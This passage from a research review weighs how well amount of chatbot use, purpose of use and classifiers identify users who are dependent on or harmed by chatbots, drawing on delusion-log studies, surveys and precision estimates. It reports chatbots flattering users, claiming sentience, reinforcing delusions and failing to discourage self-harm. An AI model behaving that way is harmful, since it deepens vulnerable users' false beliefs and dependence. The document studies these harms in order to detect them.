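Conversations with more severe amplifying factors were also more likely to have disempowerment potential. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual distortion became more common as each factor became more severe. Attachment and authority projection were most strongly associated with these signs. This supports the earlier suggestion that dependence makes bad advice more dangerous.

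The evidence is weaker because the same model, Opus, rated both dependence and distortion from the same transcript. If a conversation sounds alarming, Opus might rate it highly on both. A stronger test would measure dependence in one month and look for harm in the next.

### Do users object?

As mentioned earlier, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, which suggests that a company couldn't find harmful conversations by looking for unhappy customers. The ratings come from over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the pattern held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

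The results changed when a conversation showed signs that the distortion had already happened. Users gave fewer thumbs up than average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that wasn't really theirs, probably because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs up than average. Someone who now wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying on them, for example, may well be grateful for the help.

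Most people never click either button, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. More users might have been in trouble, or users might have become more comfortable telling Claude about it. The mix of users who give feedback may also have changed. It is hard to separate these explanations using records of what people disclose.

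### Delusions in very long conversations

Some of the worst known cases involve heavy chatbot users who came to believe things that weren't true. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 19 such people. Many came from a support group for people who feel a chatbot has harmed them, and journalists referred others. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

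One person started by discussing physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another used the chatbot to help write a screenplay and fell in love with one of the characters. One of the 19 died by suicide.

A language model checked every message for relevant features from a list of 28. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as claiming or hinting at sentience, and more than 70% as sycophantic. These labels contain many errors. When two researchers reviewed the 133 messages that the model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, they agreed with only 82 of the labels.

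These people were mostly heavy users, but their usage varied widely. The largest log had 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day from the user and chatbot combined. But of the 11 people whose logs had dates, five averaged fewer than 20 messages a day. These averages can hide a few terrible weeks in two otherwise ordinary years, so a provider watching for heavy use would do better to look at sudden increases than at lifetime totals. Five of the other logs each contained a single conversation, the shortest with 125 messages, though those people may have used chatbots more than their logs show.

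Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to bring it up.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often long or romantic conversations lead to harm. Every participant had reported harm or had a relative who did, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. Thousands of people may flirt with a chatbot for hours and come to no harm. Moore and colleagues say their list of features shouldn't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

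### Who drives the escalation?

If people were only telling a chatbot about delusions they already had, it would be less clear that dependence on the chatbot mattered. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions, most of them from the same support group. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model separately estimates the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages.

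The statistical model fitted the data much better when it included chatbots' influence on users. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it lost half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. Over whole conversations, the largest total influence was that of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

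Mehta and colleagues point out that their method doesn't prove causation. It shows that one party's messages help predict the other's, which could also happen if something outside the conversation affected the user. If a person had stopped sleeping, for example, their messages might have become steadily more delusional whatever the chatbot said. The classifier also made mistakes. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional weren't, according to most of the human raters who checked a sample.

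The evidence that long conversations change how the chatbot behaves is better, because researchers can replay old conversations to new models without risk to anyone. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and asked newer models to reply at each point. They repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for what the chatbot had said earlier.

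The comparison isn't perfect, because only conversations with enough earlier messages could be in the longer tests. But it gives a specific reason to track the length of each conversation, which a monthly total doesn't show. Ten hours in one unbroken conversation may be riskier than ten hours spread over forty new ones, because the model bases its replies on everything earlier in the conversation. Length still isn't enough of a signal on its own, because the programmer's conversations are also long, and a model that agrees with her about code for six hours isn't reinforcing a delusion.

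Newer models also gave delusional replies less often than the models in the original logs. The rate was 86.2% in the logs and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Part of that gap exists because the researchers deliberately chose conversations that had gone badly. When they reran GPT-4o on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large, so a warning threshold based on the length of conversations with GPT-4o might be far too strict for a later model.

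### Who else does the person have?

A transcript contains only what the user chose to type. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22% of people asking for guidance mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The other 78% may have had people to ask and no reason to mention them. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

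Sharma and colleagues tried to judge how much support users had from other people in conversations with moderate or severe reliance. About 25% of users seemed to have no working support, because other people were absent, estranged or rejected. Most had some human support with gaps that Claude appeared to fill, and a few had strong support. These classifications may be wrong, because a model inferred them from the users' accounts alone. For example, a teenager who writes that nobody cares about him may have parents who are worried about him.

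The difficulty also shows up in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Human annotators found at least one of 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations. That is a low bar, because the most common behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion with its own experiences, which included a user asking about its life as a spy.

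The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same behaviours. At least one version did satisfactorily on 12 of the 14, including claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs. The models found no instances of the other two, which are very close to what dependence means: saying that you don't need to talk to other people, and compulsively returning to the AI.

Part of the reason is that the annotators found only five instances of the first behaviour and one of the second. Compulsive return is also difficult to see without records from many days, and half of the participants whose logs had usable timestamps had donated a history spanning less than about two and a half hours.

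Dependence also involves being unsettled when the model disagrees, and a record can show this only if the model does disagree. Anthropic's 2025 study found that Claude resisted the user in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. If the student's chatbot tells him every night that he is a good person, his records won't show how he would react to a different answer.

Even a user's objections are hard to interpret, because someone who argues with Claude may be thinking for themselves or pressing for the answer they need. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of the 2026 conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so it probably gave some people the particular answer they needed.

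### Potential and actual harm

A conversation can be rated high for disempowerment potential without anyone coming to harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, 63.2% of conversations contained behaviours linked to overreliance, but only 10.5% contained observable harm, and much of that harm was anger, sadness or distress during the chat.

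These figures probably miss a lot of harm, because much of it happens later or outside the conversation, and users have no reason to go back and tell Claude. A person who still believes a false claim won't report a problem.

Providers could learn more by linking each person's conversations over several weeks. The student's thirty short chats would then look like one habit, and a classifier could detect that he keeps asking a question the chatbot has already answered. But the provider would have to keep and analyse a month of his private worries. The records still wouldn't show that his sister has given him the same answer and that he doesn't believe her, unless he mentioned it.

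## When both are measured in the same people, which tracks trouble better?

Chat records rarely show how someone's life is going, but in a survey researchers can ask the same person how much they use a chatbot, what they use it for, and whether they are lonely or losing sleep. In most surveys like this, people's reasons for using a chatbot tracked trouble better than the amount they used it. The main exception is a survey of young adults, in which frequency of use best predicted who felt dependent. The surveys also cover different kinds of trouble, and the amount of use predicts some kinds much better than others.

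### Problematic use a year later

In the longest follow-up, Suh and colleagues resurveyed 114 of the 149 people who took part in the five-week experiment on emotional AI use in the summer of 2024. At the end of the experiment, they had rated four kinds of motivation for using AI: finding information and improving their abilities, entertainment, social contact, and escape from stress or responsibility. In August 2025, they answered ten questions about problematic use and reported how often they used each of 13 AI platforms.

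Participants also rated their purposes for using AI. The emotional-purpose score comes from two of these, "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties", so it measures affective use rather than dependence.

| What participants reported | When | Correlation with problematic use in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional purpose | Same survey | 0.69 |
| Frequency of use | Same survey | 0.44 |
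| Functional purpose, such as finishing tasks | Same survey | 0.37 |
| Overall motivation to use AI | A year earlier | 0.55 |
| Frequency of use | 14 months earlier | 0.22 |
| Loneliness | 14 months earlier | 0.03 |

Emotional purpose tracked problematic use much more closely than frequency did. The two are correlated (0.47), so frequent users may report more problems partly because more of them use AI for emotional purposes. The published correlations imply that emotional purpose alone accounts for about 48% of the variation in problematic use, and frequency alone for 19%. Together they account for 49%, so frequency added little once emotional purpose was known.

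Suh and colleagues made a similar comparison using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. For example, people with long commutes may be more tired partly because they get up earlier. To estimate that part, you multiply two numbers: how much earlier people get up when their commute is longer, and how much more tired early risers are than other people with the same commute.

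In this study, emotional purpose accounted for about 60% of the link between motivation in 2024 and problematic use in 2025, while frequency accounted for 18%. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation were 0.58 standard deviations higher in emotional purpose a year later. Among equally motivated people, problematic use was 0.55 higher for each standard deviation of emotional purpose. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.32, out of a total of 0.54. The same calculation for frequency is 0.33 × 0.29, or about 0.10.

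For each kind of motivation, using AI for emotional purposes also explained more of the link to later problematic use. Even people who had wanted AI for information and self-improvement reported more problematic use later mainly if they also used it for emotional purposes.

### How much of the gap is real?

Participants reported their purposes and their problematic use in the same survey, so the analysis can't show which came first. Someone who stays up late with a chatbot and neglects their work might feel bad about it, then turn to the chatbot for comfort. Suh and colleagues suggest that risk lies in a gradual shift towards emotional use, but they measured purpose only once and acknowledge that showing this would take repeated measurements.

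The questions also overlap. One of the ten items on problematic use is about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage one's feelings. This overlap explains little, because when Suh and colleagues dropped the item, the indirect effects through emotional purpose went from 0.24 to 0.37 across the different motivations to 0.22 to 0.35. Other items are about spending more and more time with AI and devoting excessive time to it. Those overlap with frequency of use, so they should have favoured frequency as a predictor.

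Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. It would inflate the correlation between emotional purpose and problematic use, since both are measured by agreement with statements, but not the correlation for frequency. However, functional purpose is measured the same way, and its correlation with problematic use was only 0.37.

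A more serious problem is that the measure of frequency was crude. The top category was "multiple times per day" on whichever platform the person used most. That would include both the programmer and someone who asks for two recipes a day. The student, who visits once a night, would be just one category below them. So we can learn little from the result about hours of use. A provider's logs might also track trouble better than people's own estimates, although more accurate records of phone use haven't shown stronger links with well-being.

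Few participants reported problematic use. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 1.62, only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody reached 4. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between people who strongly disagree that they have a problem and people who disagree less strongly. The 35 people who didn't return for the follow-up had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who returned), so the study may have lost some of the people most at risk.

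Frequency also predicted problematic use by itself, so a company that could only count visits would still learn something about it. When the analysis included all the purposes too, overall motivation still had a small indirect effect through frequency (0.05), compared with 0.28 through emotional purpose.

The 2024 measurements avoid the timing problem, because participants gave those answers long before the follow-up. Motivation predicted later problematic use much better than frequency did. But the early frequency question grouped people who never used a platform with those who used it once a day, so it could hardly have picked out someone like the student. The four motivations also did not differ detectably in how well they predicted later problems. People who were keen on AI for any reason tended to report more problems a year later, which weakens the case that reasons matter more than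 enthusiasm.

Suh and colleagues found weaker links with measures other than AI use itself. Problematic use correlated with loneliness at 0.29 in the same survey. Neither problematic use nor the amount of use was associated with whether people reported a mental-health condition at follow-up, even though 25 people who hadn't reported one at the start did so then.

### Loneliness among companion users

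*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), which used the survey of 404 regular companion-chatbot users mentioned earlier, found that loneliness had a correlation of 0.10 with session length and 0.05 with frequency of use. Only the correlation with session length was statistically significant, and it corresponds to about 1% of the variation in loneliness.

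The researchers then compared people with similar personalities, social networks and other characteristics. Problematic use significantly predicted loneliness (a standardised coefficient of 0.17), but session length no longer did (0.06). Neuroticism (0.36) and social network size (−0.32) were stronger predictors than either measure of chatbot use, with lonelier people tending to be more neurotic and to have smaller networks.

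If long sessions lead to problematic use, and problematic use leads to loneliness, then comparing people with the same level of problematic use leaves out part of the harm from long sessions. Liu and colleagues estimated that this part was tiny. A session length one standard deviation above average was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations more loneliness through problematic use. But more than three-quarters of participants typically chatted for under half an hour at a time, and only about 1% reported sessions of over four hours, so the survey is a poor guide to extreme use.

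Problematic use also has a weakness as a signal. Liu and colleagues used an algorithm to sort participants into seven groups, putting people with similar answers together, and two of the groups had equally high scores for problematic use.

One group, the "fulfilled dependent users", contained 74 people who had long sessions and were strongly engaged with their chatbots, but were less lonely than average and said the chatbot had helped their relationships with other people. The other group, the "lonely moderate users", contained 55 people who used chatbots about as much as the average participant, but were very lonely and preferred chatbots to people. A questionnaire on problematic use would have flagged both groups, while a company looking for long sessions would have found the first, which seemed to be doing well, and mostly overlooked the second.

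The groups are better treated as illustrations than as types of people, because on a standard check the average participant fitted their own group no better than the next nearest one. Liu and colleagues also surveyed everyone only once, so the fulfilled users may have been well connected before they tried a chatbot.

### Company and entertainment on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study to separate purpose from intensity, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters or invent their own. They scored each person's well-being from 1 to 7 using six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. They identified companionship use in three ways, because people who say they use the app for fun often talk to their chatbots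 as they would to friends.

| How the researchers identified companionship use | How common it was | Link between companionship use and well-being | Link between intensity and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose it as their main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 | +0.27 |
| People described the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of users | −0.32 | +0.29 |
| A language model found it in donated chats | 92.9% of the 237 donors had at least one such chat | −0.27 | −0.08 (may be chance) |

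In the first row, people who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively. Among people with the same purpose, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with a well-being score about a quarter of a point higher. A company that treated intense use as a warning sign would, on average, have flagged users with higher well-being.

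The donated chats showed no clear link between intensity and well-being, perhaps because intense users were less likely to donate. Donors also had lower well-being than other participants.

Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and everyone else was wider among intense users. Their coefficients imply that this was because intense users who came for fun, information or curiosity were happier than less intense ones, not because intense companionship users were worse off. Well-being rose by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of intensity among people with other purposes, but hardly changed among those whose main purpose was companionship. Intensity therefore barely helped identify the unhappiest companionship users.

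Willingness to confide tracked well-being more closely. Among people who came mainly for companionship, well-being was about 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in self-disclosure, whereas among the others it was slightly higher. High-disclosure messages in the donated chats often concerned emotional distress, and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts, so people may confide more because they are already in trouble. These differences appeared only when the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose, which identified about 130 companionship users, and they could disappear in another sample.

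Close relationships were more strongly associated with well-being than any aspect of chatbot use. People with one standard deviation more friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters scored about half a point higher on well-being. People with fewer such ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and confided in them more. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use narrowed the gap in well-being between people with few close ties and people with many, which it should have done if chatbots made up for missing friends.

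They did find that close ties were associated with a smaller gain in well-being among intense users than among lighter users, and suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But we would also expect this result if intense use helped isolated people most. Each standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.36 points more well-being for someone with an unusually small network (one standard deviation below average), compared with 0.14 for someone with an unusually large one. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at one moment.

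### What the intensity scale contains

The positive link between intensity and well-being also calls for caution because of how intensity was measured. Zhang and colleagues' study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, and the supplement to that version lists the seven questions behind the intensity score. Only one asks how much time people spend chatting each day. Another asks how many chatbots they feel able to talk to about private matters. The other five ask about attitudes and habits, such as whether people are proud to tell others they use character chatbots, feel out of touch when they haven't chatted for a while, and would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available.

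The score combines usage intensity with something close to emotional dependence. It also includes pride, which might be more common among people who feel good about their lives. The study therefore doesn't show that people who spend more hours on Character.AI are happier.

The researchers used factor analysis to check whether to split the score into two scales, one for behaviour (daily time and the number of chatbots people confide in) and one for attitudes. Two scales fitted the answers slightly better than one. But the two had a correlation of 0.88, and the study's results were the same either way, so the researchers kept a single score.

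A correlation of 0.88 weakens the case for separating intensity from dependence. If scores on both halves follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people in the top tenth for behaviour would also be in the top tenth for attitudes. People like the programmer and the student would be fairly unusual.

There are two reasons to doubt that this would hold more widely. First, the behavioural half includes the question about private matters, so it partly measures closeness. Second, everyone in the sample uses an app built for talking to characters. People usually spend an hour on Character.AI in role-play or personal conversation, while they may spend an hour on ChatGPT or Claude debugging. Time spent is therefore probably a better guide to attachment on a companion app than on a general-purpose assistant.

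### People who feel dependent

The best evidence for using frequency of use as a signal comes from *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, the survey of 290 young adults that asked whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots. Frequency of use correlated at 0.53 with feeling dependent, the highest of the 80 correlations that the researchers calculated. Feeling dependent correlated less strongly with using chatbots to manage feelings (0.35) and with agreeing with "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" (0.39), even though that statement sounds almost the same as the question about feeling dependent.

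The 74 people who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length was much less informative, with a correlation of 0.17 and no significant difference between the groups. Counting visits might therefore have identified the student, who comes back every night, while a limit on session length would not have.

It is less clear that these young adults were dependent in the same way as he is. Only five of the 74 reasons they reported related to companionship. On existing questionnaires, they didn't score as dependent. They typically disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", and they typically disagreed as strongly as everyone else that they couldn't bear to lose access.

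Participants' written accounts help explain this. They associated dependence with using chatbots constantly, saving effort and handing over their thinking. One participant had gone from writing code to mostly reviewing a chatbot's code, and felt their skills fading. The programmer might well describe herself as dependent for the same reason.

If people count frequent use as part of dependence, the correlation of 0.53 partly reflects that overlap. Someone who notices that they open ChatGPT ten times a day may conclude that they are dependent on it. Overlap between the questions would favour frequency here, whereas it might have favoured emotional purpose in Suh and colleagues' study.

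I'd be wrong to dismiss the result on those grounds alone, though.

Some of the accounts describe a more worrying dependence. In one, a participant felt the need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Existing questionnaires may miss people who rely on a chatbot for decisions without being attached to it, and frequency of use may help identify some of them.

The survey asked how 15 features of chatbots, such as speed, memory and human-like behaviour, affected people's use. The two groups clearly differed on only one, how the chatbot "validates or supports my thoughts and feelings". People who felt dependent said this had somewhat increased their use.

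### Young people who use AI as a friend

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran a much larger survey, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

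But about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since 33% had used an AI companion, at least 79% of those users had a close friend in person, even if everyone without one had used an AI companion. Most users therefore had someone else to turn to, so using AI as a companion is a poor stand-in for depending on it. The comparison is also based on what people use AI for, so we can't tell from it whether hours of use would have identified the lonely ones equally well.

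### Prediction and cause

The amount of use predicts trouble reasonably well when trouble is defined partly by use. It correlated with problematic use at 0.30 to 0.44 in the two studies that measured both, and frequency predicted who felt dependent even better. Amount of use was a much worse guide to loneliness. Purpose of use was a better guide to how people's lives were going, but their number of close relationships was a better guide still.

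We'd expect roughly this if the danger depends on what else a person has to rely on. None of these studies tested that directly, because none compared the amount of use with a measure of whether the chatbot had become someone's main or only source of validation, beliefs or decisions. Use for emotional purposes or companionship is a proxy for that measure, and it would include many people who also talk to their friends.

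The studies are much weaker evidence about causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) covers the Character.AI survey, but that survey measured everyone only once, so it can't show whether companionship use made anyone lonelier.

Suh and colleagues' study includes one randomised test of whether emotional use causes lasting problems, because the original experiment had assigned some participants to five weeks of emotional AI use. A year later, those participants scored 1.68 on problematic use, compared with 1.52 for the people who had carried on as normal, a difference that could easily be chance. They were also lonelier (6.38 versus 5.60 on a scale from 3 to 9), but that difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for making eight comparisons. With only 114 people, the study was probably too small to detect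 an effect below about half a standard deviation. Five weeks of assigned conversations may also differ from a habit that someone develops because they are unhappy.

Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break from AI reduced loneliness among people who had mostly used it for practical tasks. If only emotional use did harm, a break from mostly practical use shouldn't have helped. A provider could therefore look for emotional use to find people who are struggling, but it would need other evidence to decide whether they should use the chatbot less, use it differently or get help with something else.

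## How many people would each signal flag wrongly or miss?

A signal can correlate with harmful use and still be a poor way to identify the people affected, especially when there are few of them. If nearly all users are unaffected, a test that wrongly flags only a small share of them can still flag more unaffected people than affected ones.

Such a test would have low precision (the share of flagged people who have the problem). Its recall (the share of people with the problem whom it flags) could still be high. A company could get perfect recall by flagging everybody, and could usually get high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, but it is hard to get both at once.

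### A million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, depend on it. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show heightened emotional attachment. The other inputs below are assumptions.

If the company flagged the 10% of users who spend the most time with the chatbot, it would flag 100,000 people. Precision would be only 1.5% even if that group included every dependent user, and 0.75% if it included half of them.

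The company could instead run a classifier over everyone's conversations. Suppose it flags 80% of dependent users and 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,200 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 11%.

The company could instead run the classifier only on the tenth of users who spend the most time with the chatbot. If half of the dependent users are in that group, the classifier would correctly flag 600 people and wrongly flag about 993.

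| Method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Dependent users missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth by time | 750 | 99,250 | 750 | 0.75% | 50% |
| Classifier on everyone | 1,200 | 9,985 | 300 | 11% | 80% |
| Classifier on the top tenth | 600 | 993 | 900 | 38% | 40% |

Combining the signals removes nine-tenths of the classifier's false alarms but also misses half of the people the classifier would have found. The student uses the chatbot for fifteen minutes a night, so he could easily be one of the people missed.

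The best method depends on what the company does with a flag. The classifier alone produces about eight wrong flags for each correct one, so an intervention would have to help a dependent user more than eight times as much as it bothers a user who isn't dependent. A suggestion to call a friend might pass that test because it takes a second to ignore, but locking the account probably wouldn't. Using time alone would produce 132 wrong flags for each correct one.

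### Which assumptions matter most?

Before any test, the odds that a given user is dependent are about 1 to 666. The classifier is 80 times as likely to flag a dependent user as anyone else, so a flag raises the odds to 80 to 666, a probability of about 11%. If the flagged user is also in the top tenth of users by time spent, the odds rise fivefold, because half of dependent users are in that group but only about a tenth of other users are. The odds are then about 400 to 666, a probability of 38%.

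The false alarm rate matters much more for precision than the share of dependent users the classifier catches. If the classifier caught all of them, precision would rise only from 11% to 13%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users instead of 1%, precision would rise to 55%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, precision would fall to about 2%.

A false-positive rate of 1% may be too pessimistic. If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users its test flagged, the test can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.15% of users. But the true number of dependent users could then be higher or lower than 1,500 in a million, depending on how many the test missed and how many of its flags were wrong.

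Multiplying the odds twice is valid only if the two signals' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Heavy users have more conversations, so they have more chances of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, and the company flags anyone with at least one flagged conversation. A person with 30 innocent conversations has a 3% chance of being flagged, and a person with 300 has a 26% chance. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of heavy users while still averaging 1% overall, precision within the top tenth would fall back to 11%. That is no better than without filtering by time, and the filter would still miss half of the people it is meant to find.

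The share of dependent users in the top tenth is also a guess. Phang and colleagues report that total usage time predicted affective engagement better than anything else they examined, which suggests the share is well above a tenth. If it were 80%, the combined method would have a precision of 49% and a recall of 64%. If time and dependence were unrelated, only a tenth of dependent users would be in the top tenth, and the filter would cut recall to 8% without improving precision.

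Precision also depends on how common dependence is. On a companion app where 1% of users were dependent, the same classifier would have a precision of 45% without any filter.

A company would struggle to check these rates for its own classifier. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%, it would need to test about 300 people who aren't dependent and get no false alarms. Measuring recall is harder because a random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15 dependent ones. To deal with rarity, Sharma and colleagues oversampled conversations that an early version of their classifiers had rated severe. This is a sensible way to find serious cases, but it tends to leave out those the early version missed.

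### What time gets wrong

A count of time also underestimates chatbot use by people who have several accounts or use several services. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookies. Someone with two accounts therefore looks like two lighter users.

Time spent also doesn't distinguish people who use a chatbot for work from those who use it for comfort. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection only 1.9%. Flagging ChatGPT's heaviest users in May might catch many students revising for exams.

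This problem may be smaller where people mostly come to chat. In the month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, casual conversation and small talk was the main topic whose share grew with usage among participants who could talk to ChatGPT about anything.

### What classifiers get wrong

Fiction is a common source of false alarms. Someone who types "I can't live without you" may be writing dialogue for a fictional character. *From Reliance to Overreliance* started with 155 transcripts from companion apps and removed 41 of them, more than a quarter, by hand because they consisted only of role-play. A company with millions of users couldn't read every conversation to do the same.

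Role-play also caused errors in Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. One was meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged many who had told Claude to call *them* "Master". One group of conversations that it rated severe included some with the line "Problem solved, my master" in computer code, which might be a programmer's joke. Another classifier rated a group of users moderately vulnerable because they were writing long stories about characters in crisis.

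Ignoring all role-play would instead miss some people. In that last group, two users briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. In one group of severe attachment cases, more than half of the users who had set up a romance with Claude said explicitly that it was real.

Precision also depends on what the classifier is meant to find. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, behaviours linked to overreliance appeared in 72 of the 114 remaining conversations, and observable harm in 12. If a company flagged all 72, its precision would be at most 17% if it counted only harm as success, but 100% if it counted the behaviours themselves. Those behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, and the researchers recommend acting on recurring patterns instead of single signs. That should reduce false alarms, though a company would have to monitor each person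 for longer.

Even with a fixed definition, measured accuracy can depend on whose labels are used for comparison. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, Google's Gemini and two people labelled whether chatbot replies in the same exchanges agreed with a user's belief. Gemini had a precision of 91% and a recall of 31% against one person's labels, and a precision of 55% and a recall of 46% against the other's.

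### Do experts agree?

Even expert clinicians often disagree about such cases. In OpenAI's reviews of sensitive conversations, they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If both answers were equally common, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

These figures are about the model's replies, not whether a user was dependent. OpenAI gave the clinicians difficult conversations, and they would surely agree more often about routine requests. But the people a classifier flags will include many of the difficult cases.

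In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much worse agreement among three psychiatrists, who used a shared guide to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer is most dangerous.

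Averaging more ratings wouldn't necessarily help, because the disagreement wasn't random. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged, so averaging their ratings may favor a reply that neither group would give.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a detailed guide to rate simulated conversations about suicide generally agreed with each other. So experts may agree well when the task is narrow and the instructions are specific. But *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots on conversations about adolescent mental health, reports that clinicians found it hard to agree on the right balance in safety approaches even after two rounds of practice.

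A model's ratings can sometimes agree with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians' ratings agree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the correlation between a clinician's rating and a model's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. This agreement doesn't show whose judgment is correct.

Dependence may be even harder to agree on than suicide risk, because people don't agree on whether it is a harm in itself.

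### Is emotional use 30.5% or 1.9%?

Two published figures for how much ChatGPT use is emotional seem to differ widely. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 on Reddit. People usually compare this with the 1.9% that Chatterji and colleagues found for relationships and personal reflection.

Dai and colleagues studied 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Their 30.5% figure covers only 7–14 August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model many users were fond of. A language model labelled 1,332 posts from those days as expressing anger at a version of the product, unhappiness about losing GPT-4o, or distress over lost conversations. Of these, 164 also mentioned therapy or companionship, and another 242 involved emotional engagement in other ways,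 such as grief, for a total of 406 posts, or 30.5%.

| | 30.5% | 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Complaints on Reddit | Messages to ChatGPT |
| When | One week in August 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| What counted as emotional | Any sign of emotional engagement in the post | Relationships or personal reflection as the message's topic |
| Who is missing | Everyone who didn't post a complaint | Under-18s, logged-out users, and people who opted out of sharing chats for training |

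Both figures can be right. People mostly post when something seems new or stirs strong feelings, and someone who has lost a companion has more reason to complain than someone who notices a slight change in their spreadsheet formulas. If 1.9% of users were emotionally engaged, and each was about 23 times as likely as other users to post a complaint, they would write about 30.5% of the complaints.

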